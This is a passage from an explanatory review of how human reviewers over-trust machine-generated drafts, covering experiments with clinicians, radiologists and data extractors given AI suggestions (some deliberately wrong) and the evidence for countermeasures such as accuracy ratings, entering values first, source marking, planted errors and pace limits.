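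*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, discussed earlier in connection with reference standards, is at the other extreme. Its 410 paid online workers labelled quotations from community conversations, some of which were about vaccination, with themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. When five workers labelled each quotation unaided, a majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them.

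Workers took no less time with suggestions than without, partly because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, and they failed attention checks about as often, so they weren't simply rushing. They also felt more confident with suggestions. Under the strongest presentation, with the suggested answers already highlighted on the form, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38%. When workers saw the suggestions as text, the number of quotations assigned to one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from four to 19. An analyst using those labels would have reached a different view of why people chose to be vaccinated.

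The experiment is good evidence of influence, but its labels are too subjective to measure over-trust, meaning the acceptance of a wrong value. Online workers also know less about the material than a registrar knows about a pathology report.

Together, the Boston and pathologist studies suggest that a draft has more influence where the text leaves more to interpretation. The pathologists were mostly recording facts that colleagues had written in standard terms, and they agreed well without help. The Boston staff had to turn vague accounts of symptoms into severity grades, and they agreed poorly before they saw the draft. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in many other ways, including the participants' expertise. But it fits the prescreening trial, where the AI helped with biomarkers, which reports usually state outright, and made results worse for performance status,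 which staff often have to infer from a description of the patient's life. If the explanation is right, drafts influence reviewers most on the same interpretive fields where models make many of their least visible errors.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies covered here planted errors in a machine draft and counted how many systematic reviewers or cancer registrars caught, though a dedicated search might find one that did. There is hardly any direct evidence of over-trust in data extracted from published studies. The six-review comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues scored finished tables and did not report how checkers treated Claude's wrong values. *ROBoto2* (2025) describes a tool in which an LLM drafts judgements about the risk of bias in published trials and experts edit them. Its developers can count the experts' changes, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out that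 the draft influenced the experts, and they leave measuring this to future work.

Over-trust is hard to measure partly because good drafts contain few errors. Suppose that, on the fields a draft gets wrong, people working without the draft would make errors 20% of the time. If seeing the draft raises that rate to 60%, a study needs only about 20 of these fields per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rate rises to 30%, the study needs about 290. A draft with a 2% error rate would have to contain 14,500 fields to include 290 errors. A real study would need more fields because errors tend to cluster.

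Planting errors in the drafts would make such a study manageable. Fifteen registrars could each review a draft containing about 20 planted errors, while another 15 extracted the same fields from the same charts on an empty form. The researchers would also need to score fields where the draft was right, to measure under-trust. To measure omissions, they would need to include values wrongly left as "not documented". Most parts of this design have been used before. As described earlier, researchers have planted errors in a data table to test a language model, and in patient records to test cancer specialists. Researchers studying diagnosis have also deliberately shown clinicians incorrect machine advice.

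## Evidence from clinicians given wrong machine advice, and what reduces over-trust

In several experiments, researchers controlled the machine advice given to doctors and radiographers, so they knew which suggestions were wrong and could see how participants responded to them. None of the participants was filling in a research table, so applying the results to data review takes some care.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

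In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

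| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. Experience helped when it was wrong, but even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of those mammograms right.

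The gap between the last two columns is probably larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions can help. For example, if inexperienced readers would have got 60% right with no suggestion, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't separate the two effects. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

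Two smaller experiments did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the software flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software and in 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

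The other experiment tested what happens when software misses something. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then with it six weeks later. On cancers the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and their eyes settled on the images slightly less often. A wrong "not documented" could similarly lead a data reviewer to think there is nothing to look for.

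False alarms did not mislead these readers. Of the cases in which the software marked a harmless area as suspicious, they cleared 39% with the software and 21% without it. The inexperienced aneurysm readers did the opposite, so people may respond differently to the same kind of machine error in different tasks.

People also over-trust advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If data reviewers behave the same way, a colleague's wrong value would mislead them about as much as a model's. In that case, the comparison inside six systematic reviews, where people checked either Claude's draft or a colleague's, could have found similar error rates even if the checkers on both teams trusted their drafts too much.

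### Wrong advice in writing

One simulation resembles data review more closely because its participants read text instead of images. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases, each with written scan findings and an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of a case.

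Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was reasonable. The results of senior residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed (89.3% and 90.7%). The wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the reasonable ones, which may have made them easy for the senior residents to spot. An error such as 31 mm in place of 18 mm is less obvious.

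Doctors also follow wrong advice from a language model when they are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

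The physicians who received only error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The second group's average includes three cases with good advice, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in the cases where it appeared, it lowered them there by about 28 points. As with the mammograms, the comparison is with good advice rather than no advice.

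Biro and colleagues (2025) studied doctors editing drafts, as data reviewers do. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Nobody wrote replies from scratch for comparison, so the study can't show how many of the misses were due to over-trust.

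The evidence on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, is weaker. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the notes, even though they had instructed two models to dismiss any suspected error the models reasonably could. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes for telephone consultations. The study did not test how many of these errors a clinician would catch before signing.

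Fox and colleagues cite a comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-drafted notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. These figures come from an August 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who are all affiliated with the company whose scribe they evaluated.

The gap between the two figures may mean that the clinicians missed errors, that the automated reviewer counted trivial ones, or both. The ratio of the figures, a quarter, is the share of errors clinicians catch only if all the automated reviewer's flags were genuine and it missed nothing. The standard a reviewer applies can greatly change how many errors it counts. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction they gave a reviewing model, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially,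 so they are not disinterested either.

Human review can work much better than these results suggest. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make no sense in context, and people who see errors in most drafts expect to find more. A good language model's errors usually make sense in context, and reviewers see them in too few drafts to expect more. The paper also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

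### What carries over to data review

Over-trust should be less of a problem in data review than in radiology, because a data reviewer can open the pathology report and find "18 mm", while a radiologist who doubts a suggested category can't look up the answer and has to judge the image again. Sánchez similarly hypothesizes that AI in general may help most where clinicians can check its output with little effort, and less where checking a diagnosis takes the same reasoning as making one.

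Many fields, such as a date or a tumour grade, are easy to check, but a performance status or a "not documented" entry in a long chart is harder. Access to the text isn't always enough either. The junior residents in the simulation had all the findings and still did much worse when the risk estimate was wrong.

The repetitiveness of data review probably also makes over-trust worse. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch gives the repetitive, standardised nature of breast screening as a reason to worry about automation bias. Readers in his experiment spent less time on each mammogram as they went on. A reviewer checking 185 fields per patient has at least as much reason to speed up.

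Data reviewers also rarely see the consequences of a mistake. A doctor who sends a patient the wrong advice may hear about it the next day. If a reviewer leaves a wrong value in the table, the team locks the dataset and runs the analysis, and she usually hears nothing about it. The experiments resemble data review in this respect, because their participants' mistakes harmed no real patients.

### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

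Psychologists have repeatedly found that people watching for rare events, such as a fault on a control panel or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, miss a larger share of them when they happen less often. Similarly, people who monitor an automated system tend to miss a larger share of its failures if it almost always works.

One reason is that reviewers come to expect few errors. Suppose a reviewer is skimming a draft in which wrong values look slightly odd five times as often as right ones. An odd-looking value has a 63% chance of being wrong if a quarter of the draft's values are wrong, but only about a 5% chance if 1% are. A reviewer who has learned that odd-looking values are nearly always right will stop investigating them. She will usually be correct, but she will miss the few real errors. Checking the original report would show whether a value is right, whatever the error rate, but she has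 little reason to open it.

Inattention is another reason reviewers miss machine errors. Careful checking takes effort, and after 200 correct values in a row, that effort has found no mistakes. Reviewers' minds wander, or they start checking only the fields where they remember finding mistakes.

The experiments described above probably don't capture this problem, because their participants saw so many errors. The machine was wrong in 22% of the patient messages, 30% of the main set of mammograms, and half of the cases for the Pakistani physicians who received flawed advice. A good machine draft might be wrong in only 2% to 5% of fields, so data reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did. The finished table could still be more accurate, because the draft contained fewer errors.

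*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) aimed to examine how radiologists respond to an unusually high share of cancers, using a test set in which half of the women had cancer. By comparison, radiologists in the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews found cancer in five or six of every 1,000 women. None of the studies covered here varied the error rate of a machine draft and counted how many errors data reviewers caught, so how much the error rate affects detection in data review is unknown.

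### Countermeasures and how far researchers have tested them

Most proposals for reducing over-trust rest on plausible reasoning rather than trials. The table covers the studies described here and in earlier sections.

| Countermeasure | Tested on clinicians' decisions | Tested in data extraction or review |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratings beside each suggestion | one randomised trial | no |
| Training and warnings | no trial with an untrained comparison group | no |
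| Entering a value before seeing the machine's | one study, with no other order for comparison | yes, but only with human drafts |
| Selecting the source passage | no | indirectly, with human drafts |
| Planted errors with feedback | no | no |
| Limits on pace | no | no |

Making reviewers more suspicious can also lead them to reject correct values. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little, but its researchers proposed, as one explanation, that the doctors dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. A team that tries to reduce over-trust should therefore count the correct values reviewers wrongly change as well as the errors they miss.

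### Rating each suggestion

The best direct evidence for a countermeasure comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). In this randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

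One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a "nudge" with two parts. The first part stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and was meant to give physicians realistic expectations. The second showed an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models from different families. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

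The result is encouraging, but the true benefit could be small. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which of them helped. The traffic light was probably more useful than the general accuracy figure, because it showed physicians where errors might be, not just that errors exist.

In data review, three other models could rate each value in the draft, and the screen could show a red light beside the 31. This might also reduce the problem of rare errors, since errors would be more common among the red values than in the whole draft. A team would have to pay for three more model runs and get permission to use each model on any patient records.

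The larger risk is that a wrong value is shown with a green light. If all three models mistake the total extent of disease for the tumour size, the 31 turns green, and the reviewer has even less reason to open the report. In the cardiology study described earlier, most of the errors were probably in claims that both models had accepted.

Reviewers may also be too quick to accept that flagged data are wrong. In a study by Fox and colleagues, two clinicians judged 46 suspected scribe errors without knowing that the models had already dismissed 13 of them. The clinicians upheld 45, including all 13. They may have been right, since the models' strict instructions could have led them to dismiss real errors, but Fox and colleagues can't rule out that the clinicians simply agreed with whatever had been flagged. A data reviewer who did the same would change correct values whenever the rating models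 wrongly flagged them.

### Training and warnings

The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training, which is meant to teach people when to doubt the machine, and still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm without preventing it. He also notes that interventions meant only to correct doctors' thinking biases have had inconsistent results.

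There is better evidence that knowledge of the subject protects against over-trust than that knowledge of AI does. Very experienced readers resisted the false aneurysm flags, and senior residents resisted the wrong risk estimates. Someone who knows that in situ disease doesn't count towards invasive tumour size has a reason to reject the value of 31. For a breast cancer study, an hour on the field definitions and the usual extraction mistakes may help more than an hour on how language models work. This is an inference from comparisons between junior and senior clinicians, who differ in more than their training. Experience also only partly protected those reading the mammograms.

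A warning on the screen is easy to add, but people stop noticing messages that never change. A specific warning, such as "this model often records total extent as tumour size", would probably help more. A team could write one from its own audit trail, though reviewers might then look less carefully for other errors.

In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests teaching users how a system reaches its output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, but his experiment tested neither idea. Sánchez warns that an explanation generated after the fact can increase trust without helping people tell correct output from incorrect output.

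### Entering a value before seeing the machine's

If the reviewer has to enter a tumour size before the draft value appears, the draft can't influence her first reading. If she enters 18 and the draft value is 31, the screen shows the difference and she goes back to the report to check which is right.

A reviewer who records her own answer first may still switch to the wrong value when she sees the machine's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 94 radiographers and radiography students judge X-rays before seeing the AI's diagnosis and a map of the areas it had relied on. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong. Because everyone answered first, the study can't show whether participants would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer at the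 start.

In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, which tested human extraction from published studies, independent double extraction was only slightly more accurate than ordinary verification and took much longer. If machine drafts mislead verifiers no more than human drafts do, a team could expect a similarly small gain in accuracy from choosing double extraction over verifying a machine draft. No comparable trial has used a machine draft.

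Because the reviewer extracts the value herself, the draft saves no time on that field. A team could have reviewers do this only for a few fields that are both important and open to interpretation, such as tumour size and HER2 status, and show them the draft for the rest.

This method also measures over-trust, which ordinary review can't do, because the reviewer's first entry shows what she would have written unaided. Suppose the draft is wrong in 40 of these fields, and her first entry is right in 32 of them. If she changes six of those 32 to the machine's wrong value after seeing the draft, her over-trust rate is 19%. The rate is probably lower than it would be if she saw the draft first, since people tend to defend an answer they have already given.

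### Selecting the source passage

Another proposal is to let the reviewer accept a value only after she marks the words in the document that support it. This forces her to open the report. For lymphovascular invasion, she would look for a passage that supports "absent" and find none. For the tumour size, she would have to mark "total extent of disease 31 mm" and might notice that this is not the tumour size.

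She might also mark the phrase without thinking, because it contains the number she was looking for. People who search for support for a value tend to find it. A better instruction would ask her to mark the passage that answers "How large is the invasive tumour?" and would not mention 31. Like source links, the method doesn't help reviewers catch a wrong "not documented". Reviewers may also just click on a phrase the software has already highlighted.

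The closest test is again the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, where source links did not make the finished forms more accurate. However, the trial didn't require verifiers to mark passages themselves. The estimated extra time is about ten seconds per item, which could be reasonable for a study's main outcomes but not for every field in a registry.

### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors, described earlier as a way to measure a reviewer's detection rate, might also improve it if the software tells her soon afterwards which ones she missed. Planting errors makes wrong values less rare, and the feedback gives missing one a consequence, which data review normally lacks. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they caught them.

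None of the studies covered here tested planting errors in data review, and it could backfire. The table below uses the better draft from earlier, with 20 wrong values in 1,000, and assumes that the planted errors make the reviewer more alert but also more willing to change correct values.

| | Without planted errors | With planted errors and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 60% |
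| False-correction rate | 1% | 1.5% |
| Genuine errors missed | 12 | 8 |
| Right values spoiled | about 10 | about 15 |
| Wrong after review | about 22 | about 23 |

The reviewer catches 50% more genuine errors, but she also changes some correct values, so the table ends up no more accurate. If the feedback also covers these false corrections, she can learn to change a value only when a passage contradicts it, but someone has to check her edits before giving that feedback. Reviewers may also resent the tests if managers use the results to rank them.

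Dratsch and colleagues began their mammography experiment with ten correct suggestions so that readers would trust the system. This suggests that a team could reduce over-trust by starting new reviewers on a practice batch with many typical errors and full feedback, before they see a long run of correct values.

### Limits on pace

A reviewer who spends two seconds on a field can't have compared it with a long report. Software could enforce a minimum time before the accept button works, cap the number of records per day, or require breaks. The oncology prescreening trial supports these measures only indirectly, because nobody varied how much time staff had.

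More time doesn't guarantee more scrutiny. GPT-4's suggestions strongly influenced the paid online workers described earlier, even though they weren't rushing. A reviewer who has to wait five seconds before accepting a value can still accept it without checking. A daily cap on each reviewer's workload is probably better than a delay on every field, because it removes the reason to hurry and lets reviewers spend their time on the difficult parts of a report.

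A five-second delay on each of 185 fields would also add about 15 minutes per patient, or nearly 1,300 hours for 5,000 patients. If reviewers instead spent 20 seconds on each of five difficult fields, the same patients would take about 140 hours, but nobody would look at the other 180 fields.
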